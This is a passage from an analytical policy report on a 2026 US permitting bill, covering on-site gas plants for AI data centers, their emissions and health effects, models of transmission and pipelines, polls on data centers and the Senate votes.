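Estimating how much gas the plants would burn requires an assumption about their efficiency. Day and Chediak estimated that 126 GW of plants would emit 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, assuming they ran at 60% of capacity and burned fuel at the rate of a typical single-cycle generator. Burning a thousand cubic feet of gas releases about 55 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so those plants would burn about 16 billion cubic feet a day, or about 0.21 billion for each gigawatt of constant output. At that rate,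 they would turn about 38% of the gas's energy into electricity.

| Case | Gas burned per day |
|---|---|
| All 189 GW, running constantly | 40 billion cubic feet |
| All 189 GW, running at 60% of capacity | 24 billion cubic feet |
| 57 GW (30% of the total), running constantly | 12 billion cubic feet |
| The 16.9 GW under construction, running constantly | 3.5 billion cubic feet |

If developers built all 189 GW and ran it constantly, it would burn more gas than all US power plants combined burned in 2025. New combined-cycle plants, which use exhaust heat to make more electricity, would need roughly 30% less gas, but most developers can't get them soon.

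BloombergNEF's 15 billion cubic feet a day would keep about 71 GW running constantly, less than two-fifths of the planned 189 GW, so the forecast could hold even if most of the planned plants never opened. It also includes gas burned in ordinary power plants to supply data centers through the grid, so the number of dedicated plants could be smaller still. The three scenarios in the consulting firm PwC's *Adapting domestic gas infrastructure to meet AI's energy demand* are lower, ranging from 7.6 to 11.5 billion cubic feet a day of additional AI-related demand by 2035.

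The groups also said that data centers' consumption would raise the power sector's gas demand by "more than 50%" above 2025 levels. This mixes up two parts of the forecast. *Дата-центры США будут потреблять больше газа, чем большинство стран* (Авдеев, 2026), a Russian-language news report, gives both parts in cubic meters. Converted, its figures put the whole power sector's use at about 54 billion cubic feet a day in 2035, up 18 billion from 2025. That implies a 2025 level of 36 billion, which fits figures from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, of about 37 billion in 2024 and slightly less in 2025.

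The increase from all customers is thus 50%, and the increase from data centers alone is about 42%. The groups attributed all of the growth to data centers, but a sixth of it comes from other customers. Correcting this hardly weakens their argument. BloombergNEF's warning that the forecast could be much too high or too low is more important.

In the same forecast, exports of liquefied natural gas grow by 21 billion cubic feet a day, more than the growth in gas use across the entire power sector. Many of the pipelines that benefit from the bill will therefore carry gas to export terminals.

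### Carbon dioxide

The US power industry emitted about 1,485 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2025. Day and Chediak's 318 million tons would add about 20% to that, and running the same plants nonstop would add about a third. They counted only carbon dioxide, not the methane that leaks from wells and pipelines.

The Environmental Integrity Project estimates that 143 GW of gas plants could emit 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, which Argus Media compares with Australia's emissions. This is twice Day and Chediak's main estimate, with only 13% more capacity. The difference comes mostly from running time, because the plants could emit that much only by running nearly all year. Permits usually state the most a plant could emit, and a plant with spare turbines will normally emit less.

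Both totals assume every plant on the list opens. If 30% of the plants in Day and Chediak's analysis opened and ran at 60% of capacity, they would emit about 95 million tons, or 6% of the power industry's current emissions. That would still be a large increase from a single type of customer.

The rush for equipment is also making the plants dirtier. Martos found that engines and simple gas turbines make up nearly half of the capacity proposed for data centers, compared with 17% of other gas projects worldwide. Engine capacity for American data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW. Engines and simple turbines arrive sooner than combined-cycle plants but emit more per unit of electricity. They usually run only when demand is high, but data centers need power around the clock.

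Two plants in West Texas, for Amazon and Microsoft, could together generate more than 10 GW and emit up to 45 million tons a year, according to regulatory filings that Day and Chediak cite. Both companies have promised to reach net-zero emissions and say their goals haven't changed.

### Estimates of deaths from air pollution

The larger of the letter's two death tolls is a poor guide to the harm from new gas plants. The groups say air pollution from "fossil fuel plants" causes more than 107,000 premature deaths a year in the United States and costs $820 billion. The death toll matches a 2019 study by Andrew Goodkind and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which attributed 107,000 deaths in 2011 to fine particles from all human activity, including traffic and farming. Electricity generation accounted for about 15,000 of them, or 14%. Coal supplied over 40%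 of American electricity in 2011, and coal plants emit far more sulfur dioxide than gas plants do.

The smaller toll does concern computing. The groups cite researchers at UC Riverside and Caltech for an estimate that air pollution from AI could cause more than 1,500 premature deaths a year in the United States by 2030. The estimate appears to come from *The Unpaid Toll*, a study by Shaolei Ren of UC Riverside, Adam Wierman of Caltech and three colleagues. The first version, released in December 2024, put the toll at up to 1,300.

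The researchers started with forecasts of data centers' electricity use. They estimated the fine particles, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides that power plants would emit to supply that electricity, and added the exhaust from data centers' backup diesel generators. They then used COBRA, an EPA screening model, to estimate how the pollution would spread between counties and how many additional deaths it would cause, based on earlier research linking particle levels to death rates.

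Any error in the forecast of electricity demand, or of which power plants will meet it, carries through to the estimated number of deaths. The study may also understate the effect on people who live next to a row of turbines, because it came out before developers had announced most of the on-site gas plants and because its county-level model averages those people's exposure with that of people many miles away. However, a gas plant with good pollution controls does much less damage than the coal plants that still supply part of the grid.

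Gas plants contribute to this type of pollution mainly by emitting nitrogen oxides, which form ozone and fine particles in the air. A plant's emissions depend largely on the controls its air permit requires. The estimate of 1,500 deaths also covers AI computing as a whole. To estimate the deaths the bill would cause, a researcher would first need to know how many additional plants it would lead to.

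### What limits construction now

The most obvious constraint is the supply of turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi have more than 75% of the market among gas projects that have named a supplier. Martos reported in January that turbine backlogs stretched through 2030, and S&P Global analysts said in August that 2025 orders were the highest since 2000 and that 2026 orders might be higher. More than half of the planned gas projects for data centers have not named a manufacturer. A developer without a place in the queue can't build a conventional plant soon, even if agencies approve it quickly.

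Developers have found ways around the queue. Thomas describes mobile generators on semitrailers, refurbished industrial turbines, and a $1.25 billion order placed with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product. He estimates that an AI data center earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so developers will accept a machine that wastes millions of dollars in fuel if it lets them open a year earlier.

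Permits can also hold up a project. In New Jersey, Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW on-site gas plant, and the bill would not speed up that permit. Under a $17.4 billion contract, Nebius must deliver computing capacity to Microsoft in nine stages, seven of which depend on the plant.

Pipelines are more relevant to the bill. In 2026, New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline to a 2.45 GW on-site plant for one of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate data centers, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 opening date. If the state had used its power over water quality, the bill's exemption for pipelines might have saved the project, but a refusal to let the pipeline cross state land would probably have stood even under the bill.

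PwC advises the gas industry that companies with existing rights-of-way may have an advantage because those routes "compress schedule risk." The bill makes expansion along such routes even easier, so PwC's advice supports the critics on this point. Pipeline companies are already signing contracts to supply data centers with on-site plants, as DiChristopher and Staines reported in May, so there is demand for these expansions.

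Opposition to the data centers themselves is another limit. Communities blocked 75 projects worth $130 billion in one quarter, according to The Next Web's *AI has triggered the biggest gas-plant building boom in history* (2026). By August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott had announced a pause in data center approvals. Michigan gives large data centers a sales tax exemption only if they reach 90% clean energy within six years. The bill doesn't override any of these decisions.

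### Why the boom doesn't measure the bill's effect

In July, almost three months before the four senators released their bill, Storrow (2026) reported in *Trump and AI spark a natural gas boom* that the EIA had nearly tripled its forecast of new gas capacity over the next few years. To estimate how many plants the bill adds, you would have to compare the number that open under it with the number that would have opened anyway.

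Later counts alone won't show whether the bill led developers to plan more gas plants. Trump had not yet signed it in November, when BloombergNEF's US total was already 39 GW higher than its August on-site total. If the total keeps rising in 2027, critics may blame the new law for growth that would have happened without it. A fall would be just as hard to interpret, because developers might only have given up waiting for turbines.

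Two weeks before the Senate vote, Oil Change International argued in *How the BAAJA Could Unlock a Massive Expansion of Data Center-Linked Gas* (2026) that the bill would have a large effect and would take away communities' ability to demand accountability and protection. The word "unlock" implies that federal reviews and lawsuits are now holding back many gas projects, but Cleanview's figures give some reason to doubt this. More than a third of the capacity on its list already has permits, but only a small fraction is under construction. Most developers with permits must be waiting for something else, such as equipment, money, a tenant or a gas supply. The bill could help those who need a new interstate pipeline to supply their gas.

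Texas has 77 of the 189 GW, and a plant there can often do without an interstate pipeline. The bill is likely to make more difference in states that have to bring in gas from elsewhere. None of the published totals separates the plants that need federal approval from those that don't. That breakdown would be much more useful for judging the bill than another estimate of total capacity.

### Stratos and the Desert Southwest pipeline

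The 185 groups named two projects that they said would benefit from the September text, including Stratos, a data center project in Utah. They didn't identify a federal permit delaying Stratos. Utah issues its own air permits for gas plants, so the bill would speed up Stratos mainly if another part of the project needed federal approval.

The other project, the Desert Southwest expansion, is a much clearer case. The pipeline company Energy Transfer announced it in August 2025 as a line of about 516 miles from the West Texas gas fields through New Mexico to Arizona. The original design would carry 1.5 billion cubic feet a day, enough to run about 7 GW of single-cycle turbines continuously, and the company later increased the planned capacity. Energy Transfer planned to open the line by the end of 2029.

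The pipeline needs a FERC certificate and a federal right-of-way wherever it crosses federal land. Much of southern New Mexico and Arizona is federal land. The bill's limits on NEPA remedies would apply to all these approvals. The exemption from state water certification may matter less than in New York, because a desert route crosses fewer federally protected streams and wetlands.

For the line to open in 2029, the company would need its main approvals while Trump is still in office, and his administration would probably grant them with or without the bill. The bill would mostly protect the company against lawsuits and a change of administration. The line would also serve Arizona utilities, whose customers include households and factories as well as data centers.

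## Past review times and model projections

Supporters of the bill argue that data centers would use less on-site gas if agencies approved power lines faster. Few people dispute the need for the lines. Even environmental groups that fought the bill call its grid reforms vital to US climate goals (St. John, 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*). Supporters and opponents disagree about whether new lines would displace more gas than the rest of the bill would add, and how soon.

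### Environmental reviews since 2010

Power lines have spent much longer in federal environmental review than pipelines. King and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group report that the median environmental impact statement took about 34 months for a transmission project and 15 months for a pipeline. Longer lines, such as those that connect distant wind farms, tended to have longer reviews.

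The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, calculated these medians from NEPATEC 2.0, a database of NEPA documents. It counted only projects that needed an impact statement, began review in 2010 or later, and had start and end dates it could find. That left 53 transmission projects and 35 pipelines.

The sample omits projects that needed only an environmental assessment or a categorical exclusion. It also omits power lines that needed no federal review, which are common on private land. A review that a developer abandoned may have no end date, so some of the worst delays could be missing too. The pipeline median may slightly understate how long reviews take, because gas companies often start environmental work with FERC's staff months before they apply.

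Most of these reviews probably began before the two-year limit took effect in 2023. The median pipeline review was already well within that limit, while the median transmission review exceeded it by ten months. Enforcing the limit would therefore help power lines more than pipelines, which supports Evergreen Action's claim that the old rules favored gas.

### Delays outside the federal review

King and colleagues say a high-voltage interstate line takes ten years to build on average, if it gets built at all. A 34-month review lasts less than a third as long.

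SunZia, a transmission line that carries wind power about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, shows that projects can also lose time outside federal review. Its developers started planning it in 2006 and broke ground in 2023. Federal agencies reviewed it twice, for about seven and a half years in total. The project also faced two problems that a faster environmental review would not have solved. The Defense Department objected to a route near a missile range, and New Mexico's utility regulators rejected the proposed route in 2018.

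Evergreen Action says a transmission line can take up to 17 years to permit, compared with under three years for a pipeline. The first number comes from a guest essay in *The Economist* and the second from a Columbia University study of how the bill could affect project timelines. Because 17 years is an extreme case, the comparison exaggerates the usual gap.

The bill does try to deal with the other delays. The September text would give FERC more power to approve certain interstate transmission lines, require grid operators to plan lines within and between regions, and change who pays for them, according to *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, an October 2026 brief from the economics research institute Resources for the Future. The bill would also reform interconnection, the process by which new power plants get permission to connect to the grid.

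FERC's new authority over transmission lines could matter more than any deadline. FERC can already approve an interstate gas pipeline over a state's objection to the route, but its authority to do so for transmission lines has been much narrower. The review times don't reflect this difference, so they may understate how much the bill helps transmission lines.

King and colleagues cite Germany as evidence that reform can work. Its federal regulator approved 45% more kilometers of high-voltage line in 2025 than in 2024, after the country streamlined its permitting. This is only modest evidence about the United States, because it covers one year in a different legal system.

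### How much transmission the country builds

The four years from 2021 to 2024 were the slowest for US high-voltage line construction since at least 2010, according to King and colleagues. Evergreen Action puts the 2024 total at about 300 miles and says a clean grid needs 5,000 miles a year. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), whose advocacy partner supported the bill, reports in *New Nationwide Analysis* that the country added fewer than 900 miles of high-capacity line in 2024. The two totals probably use different definitions of a high-capacity line.

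By either count, the country built less than a fifth of the 5,000 miles a year that Evergreen Action says it needs. King and colleagues project that the bill would nearly triple the average rate at which builders add transmission capacity between regions. If total mileage also tripled, the country would build between 900 and 2,700 miles a year, still far short of 5,000.

At the end of 2025, developers had pending applications to connect more than 2,000 GW of generation and storage to the grid, 85% of it renewables and storage. Many of these applications are speculative, as King and colleagues acknowledge, so new transmission lines would not bring all of that capacity into service.

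### When new lines could serve data centers

The supporters' argument is weakest on timing. NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) assumes that new transmission lines between regions could open from 2032 with the bill, but not until 2038 with only an existing FERC rule on grid planning. Six years is a big gain for the grid as a whole, but a company that wants to open a data center in 2028 can't wait until 2032. DiChristopher and Staines reported a forecast that on-site plants will serve 22 to 32 GW by 2030.

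C2ES also estimated that delaying the reforms until 2030 would yield only about 40% of their benefits by 2035, which suggests that the benefits build up slowly.

Some of the bill's measures could help sooner. Utilities can hang better wires on existing towers or install sensors that show when a line can safely carry more power. NRDC assumed that such upgrades would steadily increase the capacity of existing lines from 2026, adding 10% by 2032, which implies about 5% by 2029. Faster interconnection could also bring new power plants into service before the long lines are ready.

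A new data center usually also needs a local connection. That may mean a substation and a few miles of line on private land, where NEPA often doesn't apply. Faster review of a 500-mile line doesn't shorten the wait for a transformer or a county permit.

Power lines approved under the bill are therefore unlikely to prevent many of the on-site gas plants that developers plan to open this decade. They could have more effect on how long those plants run. A data center that opens with its own gas plant in 2028 might switch to the grid in 2034 if a new line brings in cheaper power.

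### How Rhodium modeled the bill

Rhodium published the most complete estimate of the bill's effects on November 2, 2026. In it, King and colleagues used the National Energy Modeling System, software that the Energy Information Administration built to forecast American energy use. The model calculates supply, demand and prices for each fuel and adjusts them until they are consistent with each other. They ran it under current policy, then again with parts of the September text added, and treated the difference between the results as the bill's effect.

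The models focused on the provisions that make it easier to build transmission lines and gas pipelines, and on the rule that makes data centers pay for the grid costs they cause. According to NRDC's comparison, they also included faster interconnection and the short lines that link new power plants to the grid.

| Effect of the bill, compared with current policy | Range |
|---|---|
| Additional clean power built by 2040 | 17 to 249 GW |
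| Average household electricity bill in 2040 | $50 to $78 a year lower |
| US greenhouse gas emissions in 2040 | 5 to 148 million metric tons lower |
| Exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) | 8 to 15% higher |

The bill would cut national emissions by about 4% in 2040 at the top of the range and make almost no difference at the bottom. According to Heatmap's *New Modeling Finds Permitting Bill Would Likely Cut Emissions* (2026), lead author Ben King said the results should be read as showing a direction more than a precise amount, and that Rhodium did not see the bill increasing emissions.

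According to Stockman (2026), in *BAAJA's Epic Climate Fail*, Rhodium supported the bill when it published the results, and the bill's sponsors had already been promoting a preliminary version of them. Stockman works for Oil Change International, which campaigned against the bill.

### Why the range is so wide

The wide range comes mostly from the price of gas and the cost of renewables, which the bill does little to control. NRDC describes the scenarios at either end. In Rhodium's low-emissions scenario, gas is expensive, wind and solar are cheap, the economy grows at a normal rate, and the only new LNG export terminals are those already under construction. In the high-emissions scenario, gas is cheap, renewables are expensive, the economy grows quickly, and terminals that have permits but are not yet under construction also open.

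A transmission line lets a region buy power from the cheapest producer. If wind and solar are cheap, developers use the new lines to sell much more wind and solar power, and older fossil plants run less. The bill could add as much as 249 GW this way. If gas is cheap, the new lines have less effect on what developers build.

Household savings vary much less. *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium follow-up, estimates that the transmission provisions alone would save the average household $13 to $48 in 2035. Combined with the other provisions, they would save $41 to $66.

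The results for Colorado show this clearly:

| Savings for a Colorado household in 2035 | Low-emissions scenario | Middle scenario | High-emissions scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission provisions only | $59 | $11 | $16 |
| All modeled provisions | $87 | $33 | $43 |

Transmission saves more than five times as much in the low-emissions scenario as in the middle one. The other provisions add $22 to $28 in savings in every scenario. One of them, the data center charge, shifts costs away from households whatever happens to gas prices.

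More pipelines usually lower gas prices by making gas easier to deliver, but they can also reduce the savings. In the middle scenario, Kolus and colleagues found that new pipelines would supply more LNG exports, which temporarily raises US gas prices in the 2030s.

### Whether the bill itself leads to more data centers

Critics say the bill will cause developers to build more data centers and more gas plants to power them. To test that, a modeler would have to let the number of data centers change when permits become easier to get.

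Rhodium doesn't appear to have let data center demand change with the bill. NRDC writes that models of the bill tend to use the same electricity demand with and without it. Stockman says Rhodium's analysis assumed modest data center growth and connected every data center to the grid. Rhodium did let some demand respond to prices, since Kolus and colleagues found that households would use a little more electricity as rates fell. They also attribute 61 to 70% of the growth in electricity demand through 2035 to data centers, so an error in the assumed number of data centers would affect the results a lot.

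If Stockman is right, neither of the model's runs includes on-site gas, so the model can't support the critics' claim that the bill will lead to more of it or Evergreen Action's claim that new lines will persuade developers to give it up. The projected fall in emissions would come from power plants on the grid.

Day and Chediak's estimate works out to about 2.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year for each gigawatt of on-site gas plants. At that rate, roughly 2 GW of gas plants that would not have been built without the bill would cancel the smallest saving in Rhodium's range, and roughly 59 GW would cancel the largest.

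The bill could plausibly add 2 GW by making it easier to expand pipelines, which is about 1% of the 189 GW of gas plants that developers have planned for data centers. It is much less plausible that the bill alone would add 59 GW, which is slightly more than the total planned capacity that would open if Thomas's historical rate of 30% holds.

Rhodium's claim that emissions would not rise could easily be wrong in the high-emissions scenario, where the projected reduction is tiny. In the low-emissions scenario, the bill would probably still cut emissions even if it led to quite a few more gas plants.

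### Other gaps in the model

Two days after Rhodium published its results, Oil Change International responded with a fact sheet written with the Center for Biological Diversity. In its announcement, *BAAJA Proponents’ Own Modeling Illuminates Bill’s Failures* (2026), Oil Change International says Rhodium failed to estimate how permit certainty would affect emissions by limiting future regulation of fossil fuels.

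Rhodium's follow-up partly supports this. Kolus and colleagues included permit certainty for wind projects but list no equivalent for gas. They therefore counted the provision's main climate benefit but not its main climate harm. The harm is hard to model because it depends on who wins the next few elections and which gas projects the winners would have tried to stop.

The groups also point out that in Rhodium's high-emissions scenario, total US emissions rise between 2033 and 2040 with the bill in force. This comparison between years doesn't show whether the bill raises emissions. Stockman acknowledges that in this scenario the bill makes "essentially no difference."

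He mainly objects that the emissions cuts are too small. Even in the best case, the bill would reduce total emissions from 2027 to 2040 by only 2.4%. In 2040, the country would still emit over 2.1 billion tons more than a path toward limiting warming to 1.5°C would allow. The small size of the cuts is a good argument for a stronger climate law, but it isn't evidence that the bill would increase emissions.

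A more serious gap is that national totals exclude emissions from exported American gas burned abroad. Rhodium projects that LNG exports will grow by 76 to 145% without the bill and that the bill will add another 8 to 15%. The United States exported about 15 billion cubic feet a day in 2025, so the bill would add between 1 and 6 billion cubic feet a day, depending on the scenario and on how Rhodium calculated the percentage. Burning that much gas would release roughly 20 to 120 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Some buyers would otherwise have burned coal, so the net increase would be smaller, and emissions might even fall. But in scenarios where the bill cuts American emissions by only 5 million tons, a small net increase abroad would cancel that cut.

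### Other models

Several groups modeled the bill with different software.

| Model | What it covers | Effect of the bill on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Whole economy | 5 to 148 million tons lower in 2040 |
| Resources for the Future | Power sector | 50 to 175 million tons lower in 2040 |
| C2ES, with Greenline Insights | Power sector | 173 million tons lower in 2035 |
| NRDC, low-emissions case | Power sector | 54 million tons lower in 2038 |
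| NRDC, high-emissions case | Power sector | 30 million tons higher in 2038 |
| Kircher | Whole economy, using 2025 as the test year | 85.7% chance of an increase |

C2ES and Greenline Insights, a consulting firm, give the most direct estimate of how much gas the bill would displace. They project that gas would supply 36% of American electricity in 2035 with the reforms, compared with 44% without them. If total generation stays the same, gas plants would produce almost a fifth less electricity. The share from wind and solar would rise from about a third to 40%. NRDC says that C2ES and Greenline got the same 173-million-ton reduction in emissions when they included the effect of new pipelines on gas prices. They also ran a version with fewer data centers, which suggests that they set the number of data centers themselves instead of modeling how the bill would affect it.

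Resources for the Future expects transmission capacity to be 30% higher in 2041 than without the bill, and capacity between regions to be more than twice as high. It is more optimistic about timing than NRDC, and projects a near-term cut of about 200 million tons a year in the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions. It did not model pipelines, so its estimate mainly reflects what the transmission provisions could achieve.

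NRDC opposed the bill, but its low-emissions case still shows a reduction. The reduction is about half of Resources for the Future's central estimate of 110 million tons in 2040, partly because NRDC gave the bill less credit for better grid planning. A 2024 FERC rule, Order No. 1920, already requires utilities to plan regional lines over the long term. NRDC estimates that this rule would save another 39 million tons in 2038, and says other modelers credited all the benefits of regional planning to the bill. Supporters can answer that the bill would put the rule into law, making it harder for a future FERC to repeal.

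NRDC's high-emissions case is a much less useful test of the bill because it combines the bill with lower gas prices, more data centers and continued federal obstruction of clean energy. NRDC says the bill may not be fully responsible for these conditions, and did not run the same case without the bill. The additional 30 million tons could therefore come mostly from cheap gas and higher demand.

### A model that predicts higher emissions

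The most pessimistic estimate comes from Kevin Kircher, a Purdue University engineer. He compared the real energy system of 2025 with a hypothetical one in which the bill was fully in effect, and estimated an 85.7% chance that the bill would raise US emissions. Representative Huffman cited his work in arguing against the bill.

*Addressing criticisms of my BAAJA modeling* (Kircher 2026) responds to Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, who had objected that the model "assumes, rather than estimating or concluding," that fossil fuel production will rise. Kircher agrees that he assumed an average increase of 5%. He defends it as plausible because production rose by 28% between 2015 and 2025 and most forecasters had missed the boom. He also infers that his critics accept the number because they didn't dispute it, which doesn't follow.

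He then tested other assumptions:

| Average increase in fossil fuel production | Chance that the bill raises US emissions |
|---|---|
| 7% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 85.7% |
| 3% | 74.4% |
| No increase possible | 51.6% |

Without any additional production, the model gives roughly even odds, so Kircher's conclusion depends heavily on the 5% increase he assumed. Rhodium's results suggest that this may be too high. The additional LNG exports would equal roughly 1 to 5% of current US gas production, and gas is less than half of the country's fossil fuel output. Exports alone would therefore raise total fossil fuel production by less than 3%, although the bill could also increase drilling for other reasons.

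Kircher has a reasonable argument for testing the bill against 2025. Forecasts for 2040 require many guesses, and a modeler can choose guesses that favor one side. But new power lines take years to build, and their benefits are hard to represent in a model based on a single past year's energy system. Kircher also ran a ten-year version using trends from 2015 to 2025 and says it points in the same direction.

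### Federal opposition to wind and solar

New power lines reduce emissions only if clean power plants connect to them, and critics doubt that the Trump administration will let developers build enough clean plants. NRDC says other modelers ignored two federal obstacles or assumed they would disappear once the bill passed. The obstacles are tariffs, which raise the cost of generators and power lines, and "intentional permitting barriers," which NRDC says mainly affect wind.

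In the low-emissions case of NRDC's analysis, the administration approves more renewable projects and the restrictions are gone by 2028. In the high-emissions case, the restrictions stay in place through 2028, and the only wind and solar farms that open in those years are those already under construction or likely to go ahead anyway.

Kolus and colleagues at Rhodium assumed that permit certainty would help wind soon. They project that it would let about 1 GW of wind projects open in Colorado within a year, and 1.7 GW of offshore wind open in New York in 2027. The New York total matches the combined size of Empire Wind 1 and Sunrise Wind, two of the five suspended offshore projects that judges had let resume before the bill existed. If Rhodium counted those two projects, the bill may deserve little credit for them, although it would make another suspension harder.

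The bill does less for developers who don't yet have a permit, because a lawsuit over a denial or delay could outlast a project's financing. Many solar farms on private land need few or no federal approvals, so the administration has less power over them than over offshore wind.

Federal obstruction weakens the supporters' argument most in the next few years, when data center developers are deciding whether to order gas turbines. It matters less for lines that open in 2032 or later, because the next president takes office in January 2029 and could approve wind and solar farms to supply them. If that president also opposes renewables, the lines will still carry power, but more of it will come from gas and coal plants.

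## Polls, amendments and votes in Congress

By the time Congress voted on the bill, most Americans opposed having a data center near their home. Heatmap found 71% opposed in October 2026, up from 42% a year earlier. Opponents of the bill tried to use this hostility against it. Support in the Senate fell from 73 votes to 62 in ten days, but the sponsors kept the main provisions that help gas pipelines.

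### Polls on local data centers

Heatmap's August survey found that 75% of respondents opposed a data center in their community, according to Moen's *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public* (2026). Other pollsters found less opposition. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home in October, up from 28% in January. After the midterm elections, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found that a majority of voters would oppose one in their area.

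Some of the differences probably come from the questions. "Near your home," "within three miles" and "in your community" can mean different distances, and a poll that offers a neutral answer usually records fewer opponents. The rise over time is easier to trust than any single percentage because Heatmap and Politico both found it.

A poll about local data centers doesn't measure opinion of the bill. People might oppose a data center near their home but support a law that makes data centers pay for power lines, or welcome one for its tax revenue but oppose the bill because of what it does to wetlands. In July, Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found that most voters didn't want data centers nearby but didn't want Congress to get involved either.

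CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, a report on a June poll, found that few people claimed to know a lot about data centers, though most expected them to harm the environment and local resources. Answers about a long permitting bill would depend even more on how the pollster described it. Before the bill's release, Alex Lundry warned that support for permitting reform dropped when people heard it would serve data centers.

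The polls raise a problem for the bill's supporters, who emphasized that data centers would pay their own way. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reported that Trump's "data center dividend" appeared to have backfired. If money doesn't win people over, the bill's charges could lower household bills without making data centers more welcome.

### Data centers in the midterms

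Democrats won the House in the November elections, and Hakeem Jeffries is expected to become speaker in January. Anger over data centers and rising electricity prices helped elect Democrats who had promised to clamp down on the industry, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Senate advances sweeping energy legislation in first major action since midterm elections* (2026). Less than two weeks before the vote, Politico had found that Americans were more likely to oppose a candidate who favored building data centers, though such candidates had slight support in January.

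This is good evidence that data centers had become a political liability, but not that they decided the election. Voters were also judging Trump, and people who tell a pollster that an issue would change their vote often vote the way they would have anyway.

Both sides claimed the election result as support for their position. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said that Americans had "overwhelmingly voted to rein in data centers." Supporters of the bill could answer that many of the winning Democrats had campaigned on protecting households from higher electricity costs, which the bill's transmission charge was meant to do.

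Opposing the bill carried a risk too. After the first Senate vote, Newsweek listed the 25 senators who had voted no under the headline *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026). Greenwood explained that the vote was procedural and that the bill covered much more than data centers, but a voter who saw only the headline would not have known that.

### From the September text to the law

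Gearino (2026) reported in *As Permitting Bill Debate Approaches, Senators Have Fresh Doubts and an Ultimatum* that by late October some senators had new doubts about the bill. Jeffries's office then said the bill "falls short" in a number of areas. On Saturday, November 7, two days before the first vote, the four sponsors released a set of amendments to win more support.

The Senate adopted a complete replacement text on November 18, and the House later passed it unchanged. *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a vote tracker from More Than Just Parks, a public lands group that opposed the bill, describes this final text. The table's entry on harm to health comes from Earthjustice's analysis of the sponsors' November draft.

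| Issue | September text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for NEPA suits | 150 days | 150 days |
| Court finds a review faulty | Approval stays in force | Approval stays in force |
| Transmission costs of data centers | Data centers pay | Data centers pay |
| Past permits that a developer can use to show bias | Last five years | Last ten years |
| Permit certainty exception for harm | No mention of health or the environment | Covers both, if the harm is immediate |
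| Data centers on public lands | No ban | No ban |

The changes mostly addressed complaints about permit certainty and the treatment of wind and solar. Whitehouse also promoted a provision to stop the administration from paying companies to give up offshore wind leases. The administration had spent nearly $4 billion on these payments.

The sponsors made few concessions to critics on gas. The November draft still exempted most pipeline work from state water certification. The final text also lists 15 kinds of action that never count as a "major federal action," including some gas pipeline work. NEPA therefore doesn't apply to that work, as the legal scholars had warned. The September text already included the charge on data centers, so that wasn't a concession to the campaign.

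More Than Just Parks reads the final text as limiting permit certainty to projects that already hold all their federal permits. A gas pipeline still waiting for its last permit would have no protection. But an administration that disliked wind could withhold one permit from a wind farm and remain free to revoke the others.

The developer would then have to rely on section 1402, which covers 46 types of energy project. To win, it would have to show both an intentional pattern against its type of project and either a bad-faith denial or a delay of more than 60 days past the deadline. If it won, the government would owe it 50% to 100% of the project's expected construction cost.

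Trump may have made such a case easier to prove. On the day of the first Senate vote, reporters reminded him that the bill covered wind. He replied that it wasn't fully negotiated and added, "I will not approve wind turbines." A wind developer could quote that in court as evidence of intent, though winning compensation years later wouldn't put any clean power on the grid.

### The attempt to ban data centers on public lands

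Oregon's two Democratic senators, Wyden and Jeff Merkley, wanted to amend the bill further. Wyden's best-known proposal would have banned data centers on public lands, a policy the bill's other critics had demanded.

By then, the Interior Department had received proposals from developers for at least 17 data center campuses and 13 related infrastructure projects on more than 24,000 acres in six western states, according to Bureau of Land Management records cited in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026). On November 18, 115 groups asked the Interior and Agriculture secretaries for an immediate moratorium on new commercial data centers there.

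That evening, the senators managing the debate left Wyden's amendment off their list of potential votes. The Senate usually schedules amendment votes through a time agreement, which any senator can block. Wyden and Merkley objected to the proposed agreement, and Wyden accused Republicans of being "too afraid to stand up to Trump."

The objection delayed the bill but gave the two senators no way to force a vote. The Senate had already voted 65 to 31 that afternoon to limit the remaining debate. It passed the bill the next day without the ban.

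The proposed ban was probably the opponents' most direct attempt to change what the bill would do for data centers. It would not have affected gas plants on private land, where most developers build, but it would have removed one way for developers to avoid county zoning boards. Senators who said the bill was tough on data centers would also have had to vote publicly on the ban.

### Voting before the new Congress arrives

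Critics objected to the bill's timing as well as its text. The votes took place in a lame-duck session, the weeks after an election when defeated and retiring members still hold their seats. The *No Dirty Data Center Deal* campaign told supporters that the sponsors wanted to pass the bill before newly elected members took office. In *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News, Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project complained about the lack of public hearings.

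Wyden, Merkley and several other Democrats argued that the party should wait and use its stronger position in the next Congress to promote wind and solar while limiting oil and gas.

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, hoped to pass the bill after Thanksgiving, before Democrats took control, according to *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House* (Henderson, 2026).

The sponsors answered that they had negotiated the deal weeks before the election and that delay would cost households money. "We need to pass this bill now," Heinrich said. Before there was a deal, Whitehouse said he would rather not leave permitting to a lame-duck session, according to E&E News' *Senators outline future of permitting talks*. He thought Democrats were already "in as good a position as we're going to be."

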